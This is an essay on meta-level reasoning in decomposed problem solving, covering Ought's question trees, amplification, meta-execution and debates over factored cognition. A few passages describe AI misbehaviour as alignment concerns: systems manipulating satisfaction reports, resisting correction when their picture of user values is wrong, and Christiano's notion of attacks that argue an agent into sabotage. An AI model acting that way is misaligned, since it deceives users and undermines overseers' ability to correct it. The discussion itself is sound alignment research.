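# Reasoning About Cognitive Strategies in Decomposed Problem Solving

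## Solving problems by decomposition, and the two levels of reasoning

Decomposition means dividing a problem into subproblems whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. An accountant who totals each department before totaling the firm is decomposing, and so is a program that sorts a long list by sorting its two halves and merging them. Besides solving the subproblems, the person or system must decide how to divide the problem, which method to use on a part, how much effort the part deserves, and when to stop. Those decisions make up a *strategy*, and reasoning about them is *meta-level reasoning*, or meta-reasoning. Reasoning about the problem itself, such as computing a product or checking a fact, is *object-level reasoning*.

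Much of the vocabulary for decomposed reasoning in AI comes from Ought, a non-profit that was studying it by 2018 as a possible route to AI systems people could trust. Ought's term *factored cognition* means breaking complex reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture" and leaves open how hard a problem they can solve together.

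### A tree of questions

The basic unit is the workspace. As Ought described it in a talk in May 2018, a workspace holds one question and goes to one worker, who has perhaps 15 minutes. The worker can take notes, ask sub-questions or send a reply. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker, who can ask further sub-questions, so the workspaces form a tree. Nothing passes between workspaces except questions going down and answers coming up. Workers are isolated in this way so that none of them builds up an unrecorded understanding of the whole problem, and a record of the workspaces therefore contains all the information the workers had about it.

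Multiplication is a simple example of decomposition. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the top-level worker receives "What is 351 × 5019?" in an otherwise empty workspace. She asks "What is 300 × 5019?" and gets back 1,505,700. She then asks "What is 50 × 5019?" and gets 250,950 from a worker who never learns what the product is for. The remaining 1 × 5019 needs no calculation, so her last sub-question is the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019. She replies with the answer, 1,761,669.

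A tree like this could grow without end, so each workspace has a budget that limits the work its question and everything beneath it may use. When a worker asks a sub-question, she states how much of her budget it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, and only that amount comes off her budget. Ought gave no budget figures for the multiplication example, but suppose that the top question starts with 12 calls, that each workspace uses one call, and that the worker on 300 × 5019 chooses to ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros to the end of the answer.

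| Question in the workspace | Sub-questions | Reply | Calls allowed | Calls used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019; 50 × 5019; the sum | 1,761,669 | 12 | 5 |
| 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 × 5019 | none | 250,950 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | none | 1,761,669 | 3 | 1 |

The top worker allowed her three sub-questions 11 calls, and they used four. Overestimating did no harm because she got the unused calls back. On a harder problem with a tighter total, she would have to think about the allowances, since a sub-question with too few calls returns a poor answer and one with too many leaves too few for the others.

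Ought (2018) tested budgets with people in seven one-hour online sessions in the last months of 2018, each with 7 to 10 participants. Nearly all the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes needed at least one to two hours of factored work, and the groups finished only a few of the problems they attempted. Participants also did not settle whether someone with leftover budget should use it all or return it. Ought called the sessions exploratory and was hesitant to draw conclusions about feasibility from them.

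Budgets limit the amount of work, but not the size of the material. A worker with 15 minutes cannot read a book, and a list of a million numbers does not fit in a question. Ought handles this with pointers, which are labels such as #1 that stand for some data. A worker can pass a pointer to a sub-question unread, or expand it to see what it stands for, perhaps a few sentences and another pointer to the rest of the book. With pointers, a question tree can in principle run any algorithm. Ought observed in the talk that when a tree fails on a problem, the difficulty is therefore in finding the right program through short tasks, not in running it. Finding the program depends largely on strategy.

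Language-model systems now use both pointers and isolated workspaces. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long prompt outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects pieces of the prompt and calls a model on them. They gave GPT-5, which can take in 272,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, research questions over 6 to 11 million tokens of documents. The system answered 91.3% correctly. It still answered 88.0% correctly without the sub-calls, so the pointer accounted for nearly all of the performance on that task. Sub-calls mattered much more on a task that required comparing pairs of entries, where the score rose from 43.9 without them to 76.0 with three levels of them. How much a tree of calls helps depends on the problem, which is one reason to decide case by case whether to use one.

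Isolation may also help a model learn the right method. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same recursive computations, giving them either the entire running record or only the current subproblem. Given enough data, both kinds did well on problems like those in training. On records only modestly longer than the training ones, the accuracy of the full-record models collapsed, while the models given only the subproblem stayed accurate. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts in the full record. For example, an intermediate value can stay in view and happen to equal the final answer throughout training, whereas a model given only "50 × 5019" has no such value to copy.

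### Object level and meta level

In the multiplication tree, "What is 300 × 5019?" is an object-level question, whose answer is a fact about numbers, while "Should we split by digits or by factors?" is a meta-level question, whose answer is a plan. Ought's worker split by digits. She could instead have factored 351 into 27 × 13, asked for 27 × 5019, which is 135,513, and then asked for 13 times that. This avoids the addition at the end, but the second product can't be computed until the first is known, someone has to find the factors, and a prime such as 353 has no useful ones. Or she could have left 351 whole and split 5019 into 5000 and 19, for partial products of 1,755,000 and 6,669. All three methods give 1,761,669.

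*Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2026) takes the distinction between meta-level and object-level reasoning from automated theorem proving and related symbolic AI. In work published in 1979, Alan Bundy and others used meta-level inference to control the search for a solution to mechanics problems, and object-level inference to compute the steps of the solution. For language models, the 2026 paper equates the meta level with high-level planning and the object level with carrying out the planned steps.

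Psychologists developed a similar account. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes the version that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990, in which reports of progress go up from the object level to the meta level, and decisions to continue or quit go back down. The meta level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level, just as the worker on 50 × 5019 has no model of the level above it.

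*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) distinguishes object-level from meta-level reasoning by what the reasoning is about, and separately distinguishes associative from formal reasoning by how it proceeds. A worker who splits a problem by digits because she learned to in school makes a meta-level choice by association. A program that calculated which split takes the least work would also make a meta-level choice, but formally.

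The worker in Ought's example seems most likely to have followed a strategy out of habit, and no workspace in the tree contains any reasoning about it. So although every tree has a strategy, a tree may contain no meta-level reasoning that anyone could read, question or improve.

Meta-reasoning is easy to confuse with meta-learning. In *Doing more with less*, Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues (2019) describe meta-reasoning as deciding how to allocate computation, and meta-learning as modeling the learning environment to get more out of limited data. Oh and Gobet distinguish them by scope: meta-reasoning manages effort within a task, while meta-learning improves the acquisition of knowledge across tasks. A worker who decides to split this product into only two sub-questions is meta-reasoning. She is meta-learning if working through a thousand earlier products has helped her pick up new kinds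 of arithmetic from fewer examples. A system can combine the two by learning over many tasks which strategies tend to work, then using that knowledge to plan the next task.

### Amplification, and why alignment researchers wanted it

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in question trees because of amplification, a way of making an agent more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. Ought's thought experiment gives a person 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each as able and motivated as the original and so fast that their answers arrive instantly. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants, and so on. With no bound on the number of calls, the process approaches a limit called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". The unlimited budget in HCH removes only part of the difficulty of choosing a strategy, because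 wasted effort does no harm but some ways of dividing the problem still lead to wrong answers.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. A human expert *H* answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of a model *X*, and Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) denotes this combined system. *X* then learns to predict the system's answers. As *X* improves, it helps *H* more, so the system produces better answers for *X* to train on.

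The motive for decomposition was a shortage of training signals. For example, nobody can demonstrate ideal economic policy for a model to copy, or judge a proposed policy quickly and reliably. If developers instead train a system on a convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, it may learn to manipulate the reports. A person who could not judge a whole answer might still be able to divide the question sensibly and combine the answers to its parts.

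The experiments were only a first step. They covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. The models learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and his co-authors wrote that these results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results also could not show anything about choosing a strategy, because the hand-coded algorithm had fixed in advance how to divide each problem.

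The other attraction of decomposition was trust. A system trained only on results may reach them by reasoning that nobody has examined. Ought argued in the 2018 talk that if a system instead works by small steps that people endorse, any bad outcome has to come about through a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought described this as "far from a guarantee" of good behavior but a much better starting point. Checking a system's steps as well as its final answers is now called process supervision.

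The full tree, however, would take far too much work to run, so the plan was to train a fast model to imitate it. As Ought acknowledged in comments it later added to the talk, such a model copies the tree's answers without copying its steps. Christiano and his co-authors likewise expected that a trained model's procedure would generally not mirror the decomposition. The argument from endorsed steps therefore applies to the tree, but it carries over to the trained model only so far as someone can verify that the model is a faithful substitute.

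### Strategy with ten thousand agents

By 2026, choosing a strategy had become an expensive practical problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September, about 10,000 AI agents working simultaneously took 88 hours to settle whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The work required decisions about which groups of agents would try to prove the equations well behaved and which would try to prove the opposite, when to pull agents off other problems, and which findings to share between groups. OpenAI says its staff made many of these decisions, with an AI tool condensing each group's most useful insights.

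As agents run for longer, designers leave more such decisions to them, and the outcome alone gives little information about how well the agents decide. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a proof-writing system that both fail with the same score. In one, no worker produces a correct proof. In the other, the controller, which assigns the work, submits a flawed revision even though a correct proof is already in storage.

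Why does a system that solves problems by decomposition need meta-level reasoning, when its workers could divide each problem by habit, as people do with multiplication? If it does need that reasoning, how can anyone test it separately from the answer?

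## How a tree of questions can reason about its own approach

In the multiplication example, the top worker split 351 by digits and left no record of why. Ought's designs from 2018 include several ways to bring such a choice into the tree, where other workers can help with it and people can read it afterward. A worker can ask how to approach a problem before she starts on it. She can also ask sub-questions about a record of the computation. The most thorough design, by Paul Christiano, uses a second tree of questions to choose every next step, so no worker chooses one alone.

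### Asking for an approach first

A *meta-question* is a question about how to answer another question. In the pattern Ought described in its talk, the worker first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and receives an approach labeled #2. She then asks "What is the result of executing approach #2 to question #1?" and passes on the answer. Since #1 and #2 are pointers, she can do this without reading either the problem or the approach. The same two questions would work whether the problem asks for a product or a proof, because all the difficult work happens in the workspaces below her.

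Ought has another version, with several approaches, for the question of how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The worker first asks for the volume of a dime, which is 0.34 cubic centimeters. She then asks for a few different ways to approach the task and gets back a pointer to a list of five. Her next request is to apply each approach on the list to the task, and this returns a list of five results. Ought left the contents of both lists open. For a box-shaped tub of 150 by 50 by 40 centimeters, which holds 300 liters, they might look like this:

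| Approach | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the tub's volume by a dime's | 300,000 ÷ 0.34 | 882,000 |
| Stack the dimes in straight columns | 2,241 columns of 296 dimes | 663,000 |
| Take the midpoint of a high and a low guess | no air in the tub; half air | 662,000 |
| Scale up from a jar of loose dimes | 1,800 per liter × 300 liters | 540,000 |
| Look for a published answer | none found | none |

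If someone pours the dimes in, the jar approach gives the best estimate, since it is the only one that measures the gaps between loose coins. The two results near 662,000 agree by coincidence, so a worker who trusted agreement would choose wrongly. To choose well, she has to ask a further question, such as why the results differ. After trying every approach, she has to choose among results instead of methods. That may be easier, since she has more information, but it takes five computations where one might have been enough.

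The pattern can also fail earlier. The list may leave out the best approach. A good approach may be carried out badly, because the worker who carries it out knows only what the worker who thought of it wrote down. A worker told only to "use a jar" would not know that the dimes must be loose. Work done before the meta-question can also be wasted, such as calculating the volume of a dime when the jar turns out to be the best method.

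Ought expected that a larger budget for the meta-question could radically change the object-level approach. Suppose, for example, that problem #1 is to multiply two 1,024-digit numbers. With a small budget, the worker on the meta-question will probably suggest cutting each number in half, asking for the four products of the halves, and computing those products the same way. Ten rounds of halving lead to 4<sup>10</sup> single-digit products, or about a million. With a larger budget, she might discover that three products per round are enough. If the halves are *a* and *b* for one number and *c* and *d* for the other, the answer requires *ac*, *bd* and the sum *ad* + *bc*. That sum equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, so it takes only one new product. The total falls to roughly 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,000, although the top worker still asks the same two questions.

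Anatoly Karatsuba found this method only in 1960, so a meta-question can be much harder than the problem it is about. Ought made a similar observation about judging whether two sentences contradict each other, which people can do easily. A tree that did not rely on its workers' grasp of the language would have to build up each sentence's meaning from its phrases, and Ought thought finding the right decomposition would be substantially harder than the original task.

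A worker can also add a second meta level by asking how to look for an approach. "How should we search for an approach to problem #1?" might return #2, which is to try each candidate on a small case with a known answer. Executing #2 returns #3, the candidate that did best, and executing #3 on #1 returns the answer. Ought expected more budget to help here too, by improving how the tree finds approaches. The pattern doesn't determine how many levels to use, and each level leaves less budget for solving the problem itself.

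In 2018 this idea was mostly a sketch. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, commented on the talk that its example of a meta-reasoning tree contained little beyond what the screenshot showed, and that fuller examples were planned. Ought later wrote that the talk's examples involved "a bit of a sleight of hand" because they decomposed fairly ordinary problems, such as estimating a quantity. To solve problems far beyond their own abilities, workers would in effect have to specify general algorithms for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right.

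Ought later wrote a tutorial in which a language model answers a restricted form of the meta-question. In Ought's *Action Selection*, the model chooses from seven actions, which include answering directly, running a debate, searching the web, running a computation in Python and decomposing the question. It can choose once, or choose again after seeing each result. Ought's *Iterative action selection* illustrates the need for repeated choices with a question about the base-10 logarithms of the populations of the United States and China. A web search finds the populations but not the logarithms, and Python can compute logarithms but doesn't have the population figures, so the model must search first and then compute. The chapter leaves the method as an exercise. Choosing from a fixed list makes the meta-question easier for a model, but it also limits what a larger budget can achieve, because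 the model can use a method that isn't on the list only by choosing to decompose the question.

### Repairing a bad decomposition

A bad approach may become obvious only after the work has begun. This is hard to fix in an ordinary tree, because a workspace closes when its worker replies. Ought noted that a mistake by the top worker makes the whole answer wrong. She can delegate most of the work, but she must still judge correctly how much to delegate and how to divide it. If she divides it badly and does not say how far to trust her results, the error can affect the entire computation.

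Ought's remedy was to keep every workspace open. Each starts with an empty answer, such as "I don't know," and one worker after another makes a small improvement or passes. When someone changes a reply, the system marks the workspace above as stale, meaning a worker needs to look at it again. Rewording a sub-question does the same to the workspace below.

Suppose the bathtub question is part of a larger one about how much the dimes are worth. The first worker divides the bathtub's volume by a dime's and replies 882,000, so the answer to the larger question is $88,200. A later worker on the bathtub question notices that this method ignores the gaps between dimes, asks about a jar of dimes instead, and changes the reply to 540,000. This makes the larger question's workspace stale, and the next worker there changes the value to $54,000, which removes the effect of the first worker's poor choice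 of method.

When workspaces stay open, however, something has to choose which one to work on next. Each worker sees only one workspace and can't make that choice, so Ought left it to an algorithm. Ought thought that going through all the workspaces in turn might be enough to reach good answers eventually, but that the order could greatly affect efficiency. Budgets also become harder to manage, and Ought's best guess was that a new workspace should start with a small share of its parent's budget and get more later, with each increase marking it as stale.

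### Inspecting the computation

Some failures are not visible from any single workspace. Suppose that a tree for the bathtub question uses 30 of its 40 calls to refine the tub's volume and one to account for the gaps between the dimes. Each worker who measured the tub did something sensible, but the last refinements might change the answer by 1%, while the gaps change it by nearly 40%.

Ought proposed a command called *reflect* for failures of this kind. It turns the entire tree of workspaces into data and gives the worker a pointer to that data, so she can ask sub-questions about it in the usual way. In one of Ought's examples, she asks how much of the budget went to each kind of operation. Programmers call this kind of breakdown a profile. For the bathtub, a profile would show the 30 calls used on the tub. In another example, she asks whether the tree searched through more than a million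 possibilities at any point.

If the data also covers the workspaces above a worker's own, reflection can replace some communication. For example, a worker about to report an area can ask which unit would be most useful in this context and learn that it is square meters, without sending a question back up the tree. This works only if the relevant information is in the record, which leaves out anything the worker above thought but did not write down.

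A more serious difficulty is that the record may be too large for the workers to understand. Each sees only a small part of it, just as each saw only a small part of the problem. Ought expected reasoning about large computations to be hard in this setting, probably for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces. If the system could reason about large computations, it could find out why its small pieces of work don't solve the problem when combined. But it might have to fix those failures before it could reason about large computations. Ought described this as a possible bootstrapping issue and did not offer a solution.

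This issue makes reflection less dependable for finding errors of understanding than for bookkeeping. A tree of any size can produce a budget profile, because each worker only has to add up the totals from the workspaces below hers and pass on the sum. It is much harder to find out whether workers have misunderstood the original question, because the evidence may be in the relationship between two distant workspaces.

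One of the systems in Ought's 2018 talk had a working *reflect* command, though it returned only a pointer to the worker's current context. In Ought's later work with language models, developers inspected the reasoning themselves. Stuhlmüller described tools that recorded each sub-step of a task, such as finding out whether a paper used a placebo, so that developers could look at the inputs and outputs of any step and see where the reasoning went wrong. This avoids the bootstrapping issue as long as the record is short enough for one person to read.

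### Choosing every action with a second tree

A worker decides for herself whether to ask a meta-question or to reflect, and she may do neither. Meta-execution, Christiano's proposal, removes that discretion.

Ought describes the ordinary worker as a black box that takes in a context, such as a question with some notes, and returns an action, such as a sub-question to ask. Meta-execution replaces this black box with a tree. Whenever the outer tree needs an action, the system puts the current context behind a pointer and asks an inner tree, "What action should we take in context #1?" The inner workers look at as much of the context as they need and reply with an action. The system carries out that action in the outer tree, which changes the context, and then asks again. If *M*(*H*) is a question tree with human workers *H*, meta-execution is *M*(*M*(*H*)), which uses the same mechanism but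 replaces each worker with a whole tree.

Pointers can hide nearly all of a question's content from a worker. In Ought's example, the context is a question made up of a first word and a list of further words, each behind its own pointer. The first word is in turn the letter R and a list of further letters, starting with e. For the bathtub question, an inner worker might ask what type of question #1 contains and learn that the answer should be a quantity. She might then ask whether the workspace has an estimate yet, learn that it doesn't, and reply that the next action is to ask for several approaches. Workers below her would have to look at some of the words, but she would never find out that the question was about dimes.

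Her choice therefore applies to any question about a quantity, and a system that saves workers' actions can reuse it. Ought illustrates this reuse with the length of a list. One saved workspace covers the empty list, whose length is 0. In another, a worker handles any non-empty list by asking for the length of the rest and adding 1. Together, the two workspaces give the length of any list, whatever it contains.

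Hiding the context might also protect workers from harmful material. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, as a clever argument for sabotage might. Showing the argument to ten copies of one person doesn't help, because all ten will fall for it. Showing each copy only a fragment too simple to contain an attack might help. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> possible queries would include no attack, and quite unsafe at 10<sup>30</sup>. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, that range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of typical English. The bathtub question has 11 words. With inputs this small, a table of one person's response to every possible input could in principle replace the person. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution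 cannot provide this protection on its own.

Working from fragments makes some tasks harder. A person who learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading it, so the translation gets worse if no worker reads the whole sentence. Christiano expected that after enough rounds of amplification the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer," who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He left open whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable, for instance by learning to use outside information and human experts well.

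Steps that seem harmless can also combine to cause harm. In Christiano's example, a worker asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a representation of the user's values. She then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The system is now pursuing its own picture of what the user values, and it may resist correction if that picture is wrong. Christiano thought that workers could not prevent this just by being sensible, and would have to understand which kinds of optimization cause the problem.

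Meta-execution also uses many more calls. The multiplication tree used five calls. If each of those choices took an inner tree of 20 calls, the total would be 100, and a second layer would bring it to 2,000. Reusing saved actions would reduce these numbers, though Ought was mainly asking what such trees could achieve in principle and set efficiency aside. People in the lowest layer still make choices that no tree has examined, no matter how many layers there are.

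### Before, during and after the work

Ought contrasted reflection, which examines a computation after it has run, with meta-execution, which plans it beforehand. But meta-execution plans only one action ahead, so the planning continues throughout the work on a problem.

| Mechanism | When it acts | Information available | When it uses budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-question | Before the object-level work | The problem | Once per meta-question |
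| Reflection | After some or all of the work | The record of the work so far | Whenever a worker calls for it |
| Meta-execution | Before each action, throughout the work | The current workspace | At every action |

When each mechanism runs determines which mistakes it can catch. In the bathtub tree that used 30 calls to measure the tub, a meta-question at the start could have led to a better method, but it could not have revealed that the measuring would take too many calls. Meta-execution could have stopped the measuring after a few calls if the current workspace showed how little the answer was changing. Reflection would clearly show that too many calls had gone to measuring, but perhaps when too few remained to correct the problem.

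The mechanisms can also be combined. Workers in an inner tree that chooses the next action could first reflect on how the outer tree has used its budget, and then ask for a new approach. They would have more information than any one mechanism provides, but this would be a lot of work for an action as simple as adding three numbers, which a worker could choose correctly out of habit.

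## Is explicit reasoning about strategy needed?

A worker who adds three numbers out of habit loses nothing by not thinking about her method. Yet Ought's 2018 talk described reasoning about decompositions as in some ways the most important kind of reasoning a question tree could do, and Ought wrote that December that the promise of factored cognition probably depended on it. The argument for this view has three premises:

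1. A question tree can run any algorithm, so when it fails on a problem that some algorithm would solve, it has failed to find the algorithm.
2. Workers who choose decompositions directly can supply only methods they already know.
3. To do as well as every other systematic approach to problem-solving, a tree will sometimes need methods that none of its workers know.

If all of this is true, workers have to use the tree itself to search for methods, for example by asking meta-questions.

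### Running an algorithm and finding one

Ought checked in practice that a question tree can run any algorithm. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, wrote a program called Affable that saves people's actions in a tree and reuses them. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Ought reported that he asked what each of only two short expressions evaluates to, and answered by following the steps of a standard evaluator. The saved actions were then enough to evaluate every later expression without a person, including exponentiation and programs that never stop.

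This confirms what a tree can do with an unlimited budget and no mistakes, but a real tree with the right algorithm can still run out of calls or get a step wrong. Preventing mistakes sometimes takes little extra compute. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would typically fail after about 100.

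They gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree with each other, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four raises this to 99%. The system used fairly small models and made every move correctly. But Meyerson and colleagues had specified in advance what counts as a step, and they describe the automatic discovery of good decompositions as a separate open question. More votes would not have helped a system that could not divide the puzzle into steps. That fits Ought's first premise, provided the budget is large enough for the votes.

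### Methods that no worker knows

The premise about workers is too strong, because a person can invent a method in 15 minutes. A more defensible version is that workers can supply only methods they know or can invent within one workspace. For many problems this is no restriction. In Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019), a question-answering system can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then asks how much of each substance dissolves in a liter. The answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and the system answer a question that the system couldn't answer alone, and nobody has to search for a method, since everyone knows how to compare two quantities.

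Workers who learned the ordinary method of multiplication at school have no reason to look for Karatsuba's. The ordinary method works well on small numbers, but using it on large ones makes the whole computation much slower.

The examples in Ought's talk are mostly like the solubility question. They show that people can divide a problem when they already know how, which nobody disputed. Stuhlmüller later acknowledged that hard problems would call for general algorithms for learning with concepts. For example, someone who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier ones and built up an intuition for the subject. Workers with 15 minutes each can't do that, so together they would have to build up the same understanding in writing, perhaps by translating the book into statements about its concepts that later workers could query. Ought acknowledged the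 resemblance to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which had failed at this. It thought its main advantage was that it could accept exponentially large computations, because it never planned to run them in full.

Christiano's definitions make the dispute precise. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and *A*<sup>+</sup> is the policy that people can implement in a day with unlimited copies of policy *A* to consult. Policy *C* is *reachable* from *A* if *A*<sup>+</sup> is at least as good as *C*, or if *C* is reachable from some policy *B* that is itself reachable from *A*. An *obstruction* is a division of the policies into a lower and an upper set such that, for every *A* in the lower set, *A*<sup>+</sup> is not as good as any policy in the upper set. In these terms, Ought claims that a tree without meta-reasoning faces an obstruction at the limit of what its workers know or can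 quickly invent.

However, meta-reasoning might not remove the obstruction. Christiano imagines workers who live for one day, have never encountered calculus, and must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could learn relativity in a day. If so, the tree would have to produce correct sentences about a theory that no single worker understands, with the understanding spread across many of them. Asking "What approach should we take?" moves the difficulty to another workspace, where a worker with the same limits has to judge the approach.

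The remaining premise, that decomposition should match every other approach, is a goal rather than a fact about question trees. A firm that uses a question tree to total its accounts doesn't need to meet it. Alignment researchers did, because if decomposition produced much weaker systems than other methods, developers would have strong incentives to use those methods, even if they were hard to trust. Someone with more modest aims can accept the rest of the argument and still choose strategies by habit, without reasoning about them explicitly.

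### Do people divide problems well?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing intellectual work, and that this was already clear from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two working together. He had seen the same at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. The problem remains even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of money to solve it. Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, as on production lines. But a plan to make AI safe through decomposition requires dividing nearly every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that can't be divided well could be enough to make the plan fail.

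Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a tree of AI workers would differ from a company because the workers could be copies of one model that only tries to do its task. It would also be practical to develop an elaborate procedure for working together, because designers would do this once for all the copies, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by the argument from size, that 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate an organization of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, because in his experience organizations coordinate worse as they grow. Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that conflicting interests explain much of the trouble in companies. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in startups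 of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing.

Both sides of this exchange still require decisions about strategy. The procedure Shah had in mind is a strategy, which designers would choose before the tree receives any problem. If Wentworth is right, a tree must at least be able to recognize a problem it should not divide.

Recent work with language models supports him on some tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment on PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, in which every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The researchers who ran it attributed this to artificially dividing a task whose steps have to happen in strict order. The paper also gives an example in which an agent fixes a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents take a step each, each of the two handoffs adds 25 tokens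 to communicate and 20 to reconstruct, and the total rises from 300 tokens to 390. A system that always divides would add this overhead to every bug, even when the extra agents know nothing that the first one doesn't.

### One long life or many short ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had put a harder case to Christiano in 2018. In it, each worker lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, when none would live long enough to understand it. Since a tree can run any program, the workers might succeed by running an intelligent program one step at a time. But they would not understand that program either, so Yudkowsky saw no way for their good intentions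 to influence what it did.

This makes universality a problem, because a tree that searches widely enough for methods may find a powerful one that its workers can't evaluate, and the reason for trusting the tree was that people endorse its steps. Christiano replied that he wanted to combine weak agents in ways that improve their abilities without introducing dangerous kinds of optimization, and that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and that the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results and running the experiment.

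Rafael Harth later gave a more detailed reason for pessimism. He compared one person who thinks for a hundred years with a tree of workers who each have, say, an hour. Both break the problem into smaller questions, but the long-lived thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, while the worker at the top of the tree can do so only as often as an hour allows.

In Harth's model, each answer increases a thinker's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so *t* answers multiply it by (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Suppose every answer from the tree is excellent and adds 10%. If the top worker has time for 50 answers, her understanding grows by a factor of 117. Each answer adds only a thousandth as much, or 0.01%, to the long-lived thinker's understanding, but after a million questions the factor is about 10<sup>43</sup>. Real progress is far less regular, but if it compounds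 at all, the number of rounds soon matters more than the quality of each answer.

Harth did not think meta-questions would close the gap, because the best question to ask next usually depends on earlier answers. Someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes might start by assuming that there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. She sees only after some work that she could instead take any finite list of primes and construct a prime that isn't on it, which is a less confusing version of the same problem. A worker who answers a meta-question at the outset hasn't done that work, and one who answers it later needs a written account of everything the top worker has learned, much of which is hard to write down. Harth suspected that finding the right subproblem might be most of the work of solving a problem. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would never show people solving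 the equivalent of a textbook's hardest exercise when none of them knew the material or worked for more than 30 minutes.

Defenders of factored cognition replied that Ought had not expected small groups of people to manage this either, and had always planned on much larger trees with saved or learned decompositions. Ought's open-workspace design also answers part of the objection, because a workspace can go through any number of rounds of questions and answers if each new worker can continue where the last one stopped. But each worker still has to pass on her understanding in writing, and Ought had tried a similar arrangement in the autumn of 2018.

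### The relay experiment

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe how volunteers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A new player, who had not seen the problem before, then took over both. This continued until someone computed an answer the website accepted. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

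The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a total of 48 hours. They started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001.

One player later commented that they made the most progress when someone had left a specific task. On one problem about primes, for example, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Sometimes the player instead opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it could use up the whole ten-minute turn.

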